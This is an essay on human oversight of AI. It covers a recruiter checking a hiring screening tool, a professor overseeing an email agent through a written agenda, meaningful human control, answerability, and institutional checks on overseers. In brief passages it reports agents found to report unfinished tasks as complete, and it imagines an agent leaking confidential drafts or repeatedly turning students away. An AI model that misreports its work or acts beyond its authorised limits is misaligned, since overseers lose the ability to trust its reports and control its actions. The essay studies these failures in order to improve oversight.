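Sterz and colleagues find three of their conditions in Article 14. The abilities to override an output and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand, monitor and interpret the system correspond to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias helps with both epistemic access and self-control. Article 26 supports epistemic access and causal power by requiring overseers to have competence, training and authority. Sterz and colleagues also identify a gap in Article 14, whose list of abilities does not mention the system's inputs. In the hiring example, the recruiter could interpret every score correctly and still not know what information the provider had used to label someone "qualified".

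The Act has little equivalent to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do rather than what they want. Sterz and colleagues suggest two indirect connections. First, measures against automation bias may also protect intentions, because the bias can develop into what psychologists call "learned carelessness", in which people who use a reliable system learn that skipping a check has no bad consequences for them. Second, the Act's penalties encourage people to comply. This second connection is weak for the recruiter, because the threat of a fine reaches employees only through their managers, who may care more about the fine than about the applicants.

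The omission is understandable, because an inspector cannot observe intentions. Inspectors can observe the working conditions that influence intentions, and the EDPS takes this approach in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The checklist covers training in ethical decision-making, limits on workload, and whether operators can halt a system without fear of reprisal, but no item concerns intentions as such. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

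### Where "fitting" gets its content

An overseer's intentions are fitting, by definition, if they fit the role "or some other relevant standard", so it matters who defines the role. If employers do, one that mainly wants fast shortlists can make haste a fitting intention, and the Robodebt staff who met their targets were doing what their role required. Sterz and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving the role from the purpose of oversight. The EDPS is more specific, and expects operators to strive for decisions that are fair, unbiased and respectful of fundamental rights.

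Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) require less of the overseer in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their template for documenting oversight includes a line for the overseer's intentions, but its example is "complying with regulations". A recruiter who wanted only to comply could fill in that line truthfully and still fall short of what Sterz and colleagues require. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both papers, so the two probably differ only in emphasis.

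*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) better explains why employers can't define the role as they please, although it is about people who direct AI agents. It draws on the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who argued that some obligations come from a social position rather than a contract. A university supervisor owes students some attention even if the employment contract never mentions it, because supervision exists to educate them. By the same reasoning, an employer who appoints an overseer to protect applicants cannot turn the job into rubber-stamping by rewriting the job description. But overseers of hiring tools have almost no tradition from which to learn what their position requires, as supervisors and doctors do.

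Professional codes supply some of what tradition does not. The current code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, is addressed to anyone who "uses computing technology in an impactful way" (ACM, 2018), which arguably includes a recruiter with a screening tool. Its authority over recruiters is doubtful, though, because most have never joined the association. Before the 2018 revision, an article in the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM, attributed the code's force to the consent of members, who agree to it whenever they renew.

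Under the code, professionals' clearest duty is to report "any signs of system risks" that might lead to harm. They must first assess the situation carefully, because a misguided report can also do harm. If leaders fail to act, it may be necessary to blow the whistle. Professionals must also obey laws and company policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification not to. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before they break it, and they must accept responsibility if they break it. A recruiter whose manager orders them to send rejections they believe are discriminatory should therefore normally object first, and may then refuse.

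Medical ethics gives doctors a more definite loyalty. The American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics require physicians to treat responsibility to the patient as paramount while caring for that patient, to respect the law, and to seek changes in legal requirements that are contrary to patients' best interests. A doctor with a faulty diagnostic tool therefore knows to put the patient first, whereas the recruiter has a thousand applicants with competing interests and works for none of them. The ACM's code favours less advantaged groups when interests conflict, which might help women with career breaks, but it does not specify how much priority they should get. Its preamble states that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Both codes are much clearer about the duty to raise a problem than about how to resolve one.

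### Recognising that a case needs ethical reflection

A duty to report risks has little effect if the overseer does not notice any. The recruiter may know discrimination law well and read every application carefully, yet never ask whether the shortlist as a whole is fair, because the tool has met its provider's fairness measure and shows no warnings.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that oversight depends on people's motives and on "the ability to recognise when reflection or ethical judgment is required". This ability is part of what they call well-being efficacy, the capacity to keep one's agency, coherence and ethical clarity in complex and changing conditions. Well-being efficacy also includes reflecting on one's own thinking, checking sources critically, anticipating long-term consequences and feeling a shared responsibility for others. They also want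 people to examine what they ask of a system. For example, an employer who asks a tool for candidates "like our best people" may be asking it to repeat past preferences.

Xie and Cullen consider ordinary AI literacy too narrow, because it teaches people to operate systems without teaching them to question what the systems are for. They propose developing this broader ability through schools, professional training and lifelong learning, partly with exercises based on realistic scenarios. While the ACM addresses a profession, they want the ability spread throughout society, since most people encounter AI outside any regulated workplace. Their proposal still overlaps with the ACM's code, which includes "recognizing and navigating ethical challenges" in professional competence.

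Sterz and colleagues could treat recognition as part of epistemic access, which in their account sometimes includes knowledge of moral and social norms. But a person can know a norm without noticing that it applies, as the recruiter in this example does. So Xie and Cullen have identified an ability that someone applying the four conditions could easily overlook.

Their proposal is much weaker as practical guidance. It is purely conceptual, and they acknowledge that tools to measure well-being efficacy are still in development. They call education the cheaper and more durable foundation for oversight, but offer no figures. They also give no criterion for deciding which cases call for reflection, so an employer couldn't tell whether its recruiter had missed one. An employer could still run a modest test based on the EDPS's checklist, which recommends planting simulated anomalies to see how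 operators respond, where this would not affect real people. It could give trainee overseers an invented shortlist with a large gap between men and women, and record how many point out the gap without prompting.

### When the overseer is also the hiring manager

Sterz and colleagues use hiring as their example of role conflict. One person is supposed to reduce unfairness as an overseer and to invite only the best candidates as an HR manager. These duties conflict if the only way to reduce the unfairness is to invite additional, apparently less suitable people, and the person may then put the manager's aims ahead of the overseer's. Sterz and colleagues do not offer a solution.

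Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both user and overseer, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, corrects its errors and reports patterns of error to others. This combination is easier to defend in medicine because both roles serve the patient, who needs a correct diagnosis. In hiring, the work serves the employer and the risk falls mainly on applicants. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, who tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

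An employer can address a conflict of interest by appointing a separate overseer. The EDPS's checklist partly separates the roles by asking that operators do no other tasks while they oversee, but a recruiter who oversees on Mondays and hires on Tuesdays still has a reason on Monday to avoid delays. Adding overseers can also diffuse responsibility, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their template to a hiring case with two designated overseers. A small employer may have nobody else to appoint. The ACM's code at least requires professionals to be open about conflicts of interest, so that others can allow for them.

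Some of these conflicts are only apparent. If the tool has marked down capable women because of career breaks, inviting them benefits both them and the employer. The recruiter needs to check whether this has happened before assuming that fairness and quality conflict.

### How much is enough, and what if the overseer is wrong?

The definitions rely on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as an essential feature, because overseers in a factory and in an admissions office need different amounts of knowledge and power. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that calling an overseer "effective" means effective enough for the context. They describe how much is enough as an important open question beyond the scope of their paper. They expect courts to need an answer, and offer the four conditions as a way to organise the evidence. A judge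 could use the conditions to see that an overseer had plenty of training but no authority, but not to decide whether catching 70 of every 100 wrongful rejections was acceptable.

Critics can also object that "fitting" assumes an answer to the question in dispute. An overseer with fitting intentions reduces risk while taking other interests into account "in a suitable way", but people in the hiring example disagree about what is suitable. A recruiter who wants similar selection rates and one who goes strictly by score will each regard their own intentions as fitting. The condition usefully excludes the racist and the person who doesn't bother to look, but it gives no way to choose between these two recruiters. In defending the term's vagueness, Sterz and colleagues explain why the standard varies between workplaces, but they do not address disagreement within one workplace.

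Even a responsible and well-meaning person can judge wrongly. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so good intentions don't count. Sterz and colleagues could reply that their idea of epistemic access includes knowing which effects of an intervention are most desirable. On a strong reading, anyone who makes the wrong moral choice lacked sufficient knowledge. That reading would answer the objection, but employers couldn't apply the definition in advance, since they would have to know the right answer to tell whether an overseer was qualified to find it.

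Baum and colleagues are more candid about this in their later paper. They accept that careful people reasoning in good faith will set different standards for comparable systems, and that each of them will be uncertain which moral considerations apply. They therefore want a person's standards to be open to revision and to challenge by those affected. This is sensible, but it means that good oversight depends partly on other people correcting the overseer, and not only on the overseer's own character. Under the ACM's code, people whose well-intended actions cause harm must also undo or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a recruiter who discovers in March that the January shortlist wrongly excluded someone should try to reopen that person's application.

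### Applying the four conditions to the recruiter

The recruiter can override any of the thousand outputs and stop the tool, which is enough causal power if the overrides have an effect. The recruiter would have only nominal power if the interviewers ignored any name the tool had not selected, or if a manager banned changes. The EDPS reports that in Poland, where public employment offices used a tool to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019, staff had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The recruiter cannot change the provider's criteria, but can disregard the results and report the problem.

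The recruiter's main weakness is a lack of knowledge. Neither the selection rates nor the provider's fairness measure can show whether the labels are wrong, so the recruiter has to read some rejected applications. Reading only the women's would treat the men unequally, so a reasonable plan is to read a random quarter of the rejected applications from each group, or 105 from men and 80 from women. At five minutes each, this takes about 15 hours. If the provider has mislabelled 40 women with career breaks, 20 to 40 of them are among the rejected, and the sample should include about five to ten. That is too few to prove a pattern statistically, but a recruiter who kept finding capable women with career breaks among the rejected would know what to investigate.

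Most people would lose concentration if they did fifteen hours of reading in one stretch, so self-control depends on spreading the work over several days. If the employer wants the result by tomorrow morning, the recruiter should explain that the check won't be reliable.

As for intentions, the recruiter must want to find wrongful rejections, including those of men, even if this delays the hiring round. If their bonus depends on filling posts quickly, they should tell the employer and ask for someone else to check the decision.

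On this view, the recruiter should hold back the rejections while reading, and report any problem with career breaks to the employer and the provider. The recruiter should also invite any qualified men and women they find, without waiting for a lawyer to decide. But the 555 rejected applicants outside the sample would then have an equal claim to have their applications read. That would take another 46 hours, which only the employer can pay for.

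If the reading reveals no fault in the labels, the women's selection rate is still two-thirds of the men's. One conscientious recruiter might accept that result, while another might ask for a looser threshold for everyone, which would add 154 interviews. Both could meet all four conditions, and Sterz and colleagues offer no way to decide between them.

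## The view that the main duty falls on those who set the system's task in advance

Another view of responsible oversight places the main duty on whoever sets the system's task and limits before it runs. By the time the recruiter sees the shortlist, the provider has fixed the criteria, the employer has planned 260 interviews, and a thousand people are waiting. Someone could have decided whether to pay for the 154 extra interviews months earlier, when the employer bought the tool.

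The case for this view is clearest with AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without asking permission for each one. Baum and colleagues use the example of a "secretary agent" that manages the email of a professor who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges or declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 an hour over an eight-hour day and she spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take two hours and 40 minutes, in which she could answer much of the mail herself.

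She could look at weekly totals instead, but they come too late and may hide what matters. In one of Baum and colleagues' illustrations, the agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. Because students tend to ask at short notice, they are most of the people it turns away over the week, although the professor considers supervising them one of her main duties. In another, it forwards unpublished manuscripts half a dozen times, always to a colleague who asked and had some reason to see the work. Each exchange looks acceptable, but together they put confidential work into circulation, and a report on Friday comes too late to undo that.

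### Meaningful human control

The idea that people can control a machine without approving its every action developed in the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but not on what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition. They did not think it was enough to have a person somewhere in the process, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has an effect but hardly any control. They adapted a theory of free will on which people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Their definition has two necessary conditions:

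- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons were different, it would behave differently.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

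Tracking concerns what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record does not prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, but only because most wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, the professor's agent might decline the right meetings for a month only because no student wrote at short notice.

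Tracing fails if the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although they mean no harm, none of them both knows about the danger and feels obliged to prevent it.

Neither condition requires a person to act just before the machine does. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general requirement, although they doubted that commanders at the time understood the technology well enough. Wood (2025) argues that limits set beforehand on operations and targets can preserve control and clear responsibility, even for weapons that select targets with no human watching. Meaningful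 control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

### Why obeying the driver is not enough

The definition leaves open which reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort reasons by how closely they are connected to an action. Proximal reasons are simple and immediate, like the intention to steer right. Distal reasons, such as plans, values and social norms, are broader and usually further from the action in time.

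Their example is a crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and its driver died. The driver was supposed to stay alert and, according to the company, had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. The car did respond to his proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car could not recognise that his inattention was putting this plan at risk. A car that tracked the plan might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he didn't respond.

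The email agent can fail in the same way, by handling each message sensibly while neglecting the professor's commitment to her students. A human assistant learns about such commitments through training, office life and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent does not reliably learn them this way, so the person who delegates must write them down. Current agents have a good deal of information about what professors generally owe their students, but not about how this professor ranks a thesis deadline against a report to her funder.

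### What the professor writes down

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a "normative agenda" and the practice of writing and revising it "anticipatory oversight". The agenda has four kinds of content, illustrated here with invented entries for the professor.

| Content | What it settles | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep two mornings a week free for research, except for urgent student meetings |
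| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may do, and with which data and people | Decline meetings if necessary, but send no unpublished work to outsiders |
| Considerations | Values and norms to weigh when no instruction settles a case | Mentorship, confidentiality, good relations with collaborators |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must stop and ask | An unfamiliar kind of request, or a run of refusals to one group |

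Much of this comes with the professor's roles as a supervisor, colleague and employee, so she does not have to invent it all. Those roles also help to answer the question of whose reasons the agent should follow. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argued that a system should track reasons that really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates its user. But if such reasons apply to everyone, a system that follows them isn't under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues reply that the duty to mentor these students is the professor's own because she supervises them, so an agent that follows it is following her reasons.

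The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build in limits such as blocks on certain tools, or add outside safeguards such as a monitor that returns control to a person.

The professor then drafts the agenda, perhaps testing it on simulated messages, and the agent acts under it. She reads what the agent did, revises the draft and repeats the cycle. She might check individual messages when the agent flags them, read through its actions each evening, and look for patterns once a month. These checks also show her what she left out. She may realise only when she sees a week of refusals that she had assumed students come first but never written it down. The students can also object.

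One could object that specifying the task in advance is system design, not oversight, since the AI Act's duties concern oversight during use. Baum and colleagues count specification as part of use, because the user configures the agent for each task and keeps revising the configuration. They also keep live intervention for cases that meet an escalation trigger.

They distinguish four failures, partly because different people must answer for them. Suppose a confidential manuscript reaches a rival group:

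- In a specification failure, the professor left confidentiality out of the agenda, so she must answer.
- In a translation failure, she included it, but the software turned it into something the agent couldn't apply properly, such as a block on files with "confidential" in the name. The provider must answer.
- In a compliance failure, the agent had a usable instruction and sent the manuscript anyway. The provider must answer for this too.
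- In an inspection failure, earlier leaks were in the logs and nobody noticed. The professor must answer if she didn't read the logs, and the provider if nobody could have made sense of them.

Baum and colleagues doubt that existing agents are ready for this kind of oversight. They cite a 2026 test of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the software can represent reasons, keep records that people can follow, and reliably adopt revisions. Those who set the task in advance therefore also have a duty not to start if nobody can oversee the result.

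### A message that no instruction covers

Suppose the professor's agenda lets the agent decline unsolicited media requests, tells it to help collaborators promptly, and lets it share drafts with them. A long-standing collaborator who also writes for a science magazine asks for a comment on her latest results, and for the draft paper, by five o'clock. The agent may decline because this is a media request, but it should also help and may send the draft because she is a collaborator. A standard refusal would offend a colleague, but if the agent sends the draft, unpublished results may appear in a magazine.

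Baum and colleagues, who mention a case like this in passing, treat instructions as default reasons that further facts can defeat. The sender is a collaborator, so the agent no longer has permission to decline. But he is writing as a journalist, so the usual reason for sharing drafts with him no longer applies. Good relations still favour a quick reply, and confidentiality rules out sending the draft. The agent still has no instruction about whether to comment on the results, so it should send a friendly acknowledgement and ask the professor well before five.

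Suppose she gives him a comment but no draft. When she next revises the agenda, recording her reason would be more useful than adding a rule about this one man. Her reason is that what people may see depends on the capacity in which they are writing as well as on who they are. The agent could then apply that reason to a student who writes for the university newspaper.

All this depends on the agent recognising that the message is unusual. If it files the message under "collaborators" based on the address, it will send the draft without asking. Baum and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled tidy moral examples well but struggled to find the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Newer models may do better, but the professor would have to test her own agent to find out.

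### Why someone can owe an answer without being at fault

Suppose the professor wrote a careful agenda and read the logs, but a collaborator's confidential draft leaked through a kind of exchange that nobody had foreseen. On many accounts of responsibility, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have foreseen or controlled what happened. Baum and colleagues think the professor is still answerable to the collaborator. They take this idea from their co-author, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who calls it strict moral answerability, using "strict" in the legal sense of "regardless of fault".

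Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Drivers must guard against hitting pedestrians. This driver took every reasonable precaution, but his driving still caused the harm that the precautions were supposed to prevent.
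2. When people don't do what they had reason to do, even for a good excuse, the reason remains and calls for the next best thing. Parents who cannot take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.
3. If the driver dismissed the child's death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show the parents disrespect. The next best thing for him to do includes acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care.
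4. The parents are therefore entitled to an answer from him, although he was not at fault.

The second step comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who was writing about people who fail to act on their reasons. The driver did act on his, so Kiener has to extend the principle to precautions that fail through bad luck. Kiener presents the result as the best explanation of such cases, not as conclusive proof. Critics could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but call this decency instead of responsibility. That description seems too weak, because a kind stranger might also comfort the parents, but only the driver owes them an account of how he drove.

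Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, denies that the driver is answerable. He holds that people answer for harms that reflect their judgement, and that this driver has no reason to change how he makes decisions. Shoemaker also argues that people must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which an unforeseeable accident does not give them. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could take precautions. A driver who checks the brakes is already responding to the reasons against hitting a child. This reply removes Shoemaker's objection about opportunity, but whether the driver is answerable still depends on the argument about the next best thing.

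In the email case, the agenda is the professor's precaution, and each time she revises it she has another chance to respond to the reasons against a leak. If a leak occurs anyway, she can justify what the agent did, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, such as a gap in the agenda that she couldn't reasonably have known about. She can also argue that the harm was outside her role or that her agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she should acknowledge her part and apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Under strict legal liability, by contrast, proof that she had taken care would make no difference.

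She also cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that the software's provider is answerable too. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where everyone's slice shrinks as more people share it. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, and it may be fair to approach others first, but that person is still answerable.

### Luck and the appearance of control

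Two professors could have identical agendas, yet only one receives the strange message that leads to a leak and has to face an angry collaborator. Baum and colleagues concede that moral luck remains in their account, but it now depends on whether the agenda happens to cover the cases that arise, whereas under live oversight it depends on whether the agent happens to behave well.

They reply that bad luck doesn't put someone at fault. The unlucky professor must give an answer, but she has an excuse if a careful person could have left the same gap. They add that answerability "holds either way", whether or not events go well. This is hard to reconcile with Kiener's condition, which applies only to people who have caused harm. The lucky professor has harmed nobody, so under that condition she owes nobody an answer. Luck therefore still affects who must answer, although this is less unfair than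 letting it decide whom to blame.

In practice, the paperwork may create an illusion of control. At 40 items an hour, the agent produces 1,600 log entries in a working week, and the professor could sign them off every Friday without reading any. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and an impressive agenda could help hide that lack of power.

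Baum and colleagues accept the danger and claim only to make it easier to spot. A list of prohibitions with no reasons behind it is a warning sign, and so is an inspection record that always omits patterns across many actions. The professor also remains answerable no matter how many forms she has completed. The definition of tracking suggests another check. She could move student meetings to the top of the agenda in a test copy of the system and run it on last month's messages. If the agent still declined as many students as before, the agenda would not be controlling it.

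### When the reasons do not pick out one answer

Tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, will determine what the system should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that they often won't. One of Kozlovski's examples, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a small pay rise for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it usually doesn't.

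Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a system could follow an immediate reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. In their example, a car gives a driver called Lucy manual control when she asks for it, but takes over again when she fails to slow down for an obstacle. The rule works here because safety clearly matters more than Lucy's wish to steer. Kozlovski contrasts this with an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied, perhaps over unpaid wages. The officer has to weigh deterrence against reconciliation, and Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to give each a score and calculate the best punishment.

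The problem also affects tracing, because the person in charge may be unable to explain the choice. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. A user who points out that the pear is sweet does not learn why creaminess outweighed sweetness. Similarly, a hiring tool might cite one applicant's experience without showing why it mattered more than another's qualifications.

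Baum and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but they expect inspection to reveal cases in which the agent had to choose because the agenda did not rank two considerations. The professor may then realise that she had a ranking in mind, or that she is unsure. If she is unsure, she could follow a proposal by the philosopher Ruth Chang, which Kozlovski discusses. Chang thinks that when reasons leave two options on a par, people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to choose it.

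This is convincing for choices about the professor's own life, such as whether to spend her free mornings on a book or on experiments. It is less convincing when other people bear the consequences. An employer that commits to one measure of fairness defines its tool's task without giving rejected applicants a reason to accept that measure.

### What to settle before the hiring tool runs

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person overseeing one or more agents, and exclude cases where an institution is in charge. A screening tool is also much simpler than an agent. But the hiring case has the same difficulty, because the gap between men and women appears only in the totals. A head of recruitment who decides how to use the tool is in much the same position as the professor.

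The head of recruitment should have asked for a trial on the previous year's applications before using the tool. If those applicants were similar, the trial would have shown women's selection rate at about two-thirds of men's, while nobody was waiting for a decision. The head could then have settled several matters with the provider and the employer's lawyers, and recorded the reasons:

- what "qualified" means, and whether a career break should count against anyone;
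- whether equal accuracy or similar selection rates should take priority, and whether the employer would pay for 414 interviews to achieve both;
- what the recruiter may change, such as the threshold for everyone, and what they may not, such as adding names because of sex;
- when to hold all rejections, for example if one sex's selection rate falls below 80% of the other's, and which manager must then decide within two days;
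- how many rejected applications someone will read in each round, and who can change the criteria if the reading reveals a fault.

The 80% trigger would be the employer's own choice, and none of these decisions would make an unlawful shortlist lawful. Baum and colleagues think writing an agenda could fall under the employer's duties in Article 26. They leave open whether it could also count as a "substantial modification" that turns the employer into a provider. The lawyers should consider that question before the employer changes the provider's criteria.

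With these decisions in place, the recruiter would see that the ratio of 0.67 was below the trigger, hold the rejections and call the named manager. The manager would check for faults in the criteria and then apply the priority the employer had already chosen. If nobody had chosen one, the recruiter would still have to raise the problem, but the head of recruitment would have to answer for the missing priority.

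Suppose the employer had chosen equal accuracy for reasons its lawyers accepted, and the check had found no fault. The recruiter would then invite the 180 men and 80 women. If a qualified woman the tool had missed asked why the employer had accepted such a large gap, the head of recruitment would owe her those reasons, even if the decision was lawful.

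## The view that institutions, not individual overseers, must justify oversight

Some scholars think that before an organisation uses an algorithm, people outside it should examine its reasons, and someone should test whether its staff can oversee the tool. On their view, a conscientious overseer cannot make up for a decision that the institution never justified. If an employer skips both steps, its head of recruitment can still tell a rejected applicant why it accepted a large gap, but the company has settled the matter in private.

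### What Green found in 41 policies

The best-known version of the argument concerns governments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in official decisions. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some go further and require "meaningful" human input.

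All of them assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Green argued that the research suggested otherwise. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, by the legal scholar Johann Laux (2023), summarises evidence that people rely on algorithms too much in some settings and too little in others, and that they judge an algorithm's accuracy badly. Green also cited studies from 1999 and 2010 to cast doubt on whether training would solve the problem. The task is awkward because an agency usually buys an algorithm in the belief that it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

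Green's second criticism is that if overseers cannot correct a faulty algorithm, requiring them mainly makes the algorithm look acceptable. The agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each case, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice, so neither has to defend the algorithm itself. In State v. Loomis (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it.

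The two criticisms need different evidence. Experiments can show whether people catch errors, but the claim about legitimacy concerns politics, and a survey of policies cannot establish it. That would require comparing the algorithms agencies adopt under oversight rules with those they would have adopted without the rules. Green makes a plausible case for the effect but does not measure it.

The evidence on overseers also dates from 2022 or earlier. Later work has not overturned it, but has made the conclusion more conditional. Gaube and colleagues, writing in March 2026 with access to newer studies, agree that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones. They think the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood, but they do not call it impossible. Laux thinks no general verdict on overseers is available, because untrained people may defer too readily to an algorithm while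 experts may trust themselves too much. This does not undermine Green's proposal, which depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it.

Policymakers still tend to assume that human oversight works. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, although some state bills add impact assessments and oversight by agencies. Green was still arguing against this assumption in February 2025, when the Financial Times quoted the remark that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025).

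### Justify first, then ask the public

Green would replace the duty to appoint an overseer with a two-stage procedure. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. If no such evidence exists, the agency must run experiments in which people and the algorithm make decisions together. Second, the public reviews the justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

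A city personnel office might want to buy the screening tool and promise that a recruiter will catch any discrimination. Under Green's first stage, the office would have to test that promise before the tool rejected anyone. It could give 20 recruiters invented shortlists, half of which had a large gap between men and women. If recruiters who read applications one at a time missed most of the gaps, the office would have to give them a chart of the totals and repeat the test, or drop the promise.

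Laux supports the idea but points out that a test needs a benchmark, which people may not agree on. Almost everyone agrees that a safety system should prevent deaths, but people disagree about what makes a shortlist fair. A report full of test results could make such disputed values look settled. For example, the personnel office could prove that its recruiters notice every ratio below 0.8 without showing that 0.8 is the right threshold.

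Green's second stage partly addresses this. A public body that approves the figure has the authority to choose among reasonable standards, while a recruiter or an experimenter does not. Its vote doesn't make the figure fair, but people who think the figure is unfair know whom to persuade.

### The moral crumple zone

An institution that skips this work also exposes its overseers to blame for failures they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the operator nearest to a failure in an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the human.

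One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

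In the other case, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

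The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges. Two famous accidents cannot show how often blame is misplaced, and Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly American ones, rather than legal liability. Her explanation of how blame becomes misplaced is more useful. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its specification, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

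The hiring case has the same structure. The tool meets its provider's fairness measure exactly, so if a newspaper reports that the employer passed over capable women, the provider can show that its product worked. Suspicion then falls on the recruiter who approved the list.

Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians largely escaped blame because they had no way of seeing the malfunction, and because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the overdoses. This implies that employers who try to improve oversight cheaply, by giving recruiters a chart of selection rates but no authority to act on it, make those recruiters easier to blame than if they had never seen the gap in those rates.

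### Building distrust into the institution

Laux's remedy starts from a paradox that the sociologist Piotr Sztompka found in democracy. Citizens can reasonably trust a democratic government because its design assumes that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections remove them, courts review them and rival institutions check them. Laux wants the same suspicion of AI overseers, whether they can shape a decision as it happens, like the recruiter, or only correct it afterwards, like an outside auditor. Either may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. Six principles follow:

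- Justification: the institution shows that its overseers are competent, preferably by testing them.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win the next contract.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to prevail.
- Limited competence: no oversight body holds all the power, and others with similar expertise can check it.
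- Justiciability and accountability: people affected can appeal or go to court, and negligent overseers might face liability.
- Transparency: the institution discloses whether a person is really involved, how the oversight works and how well overseers perform.

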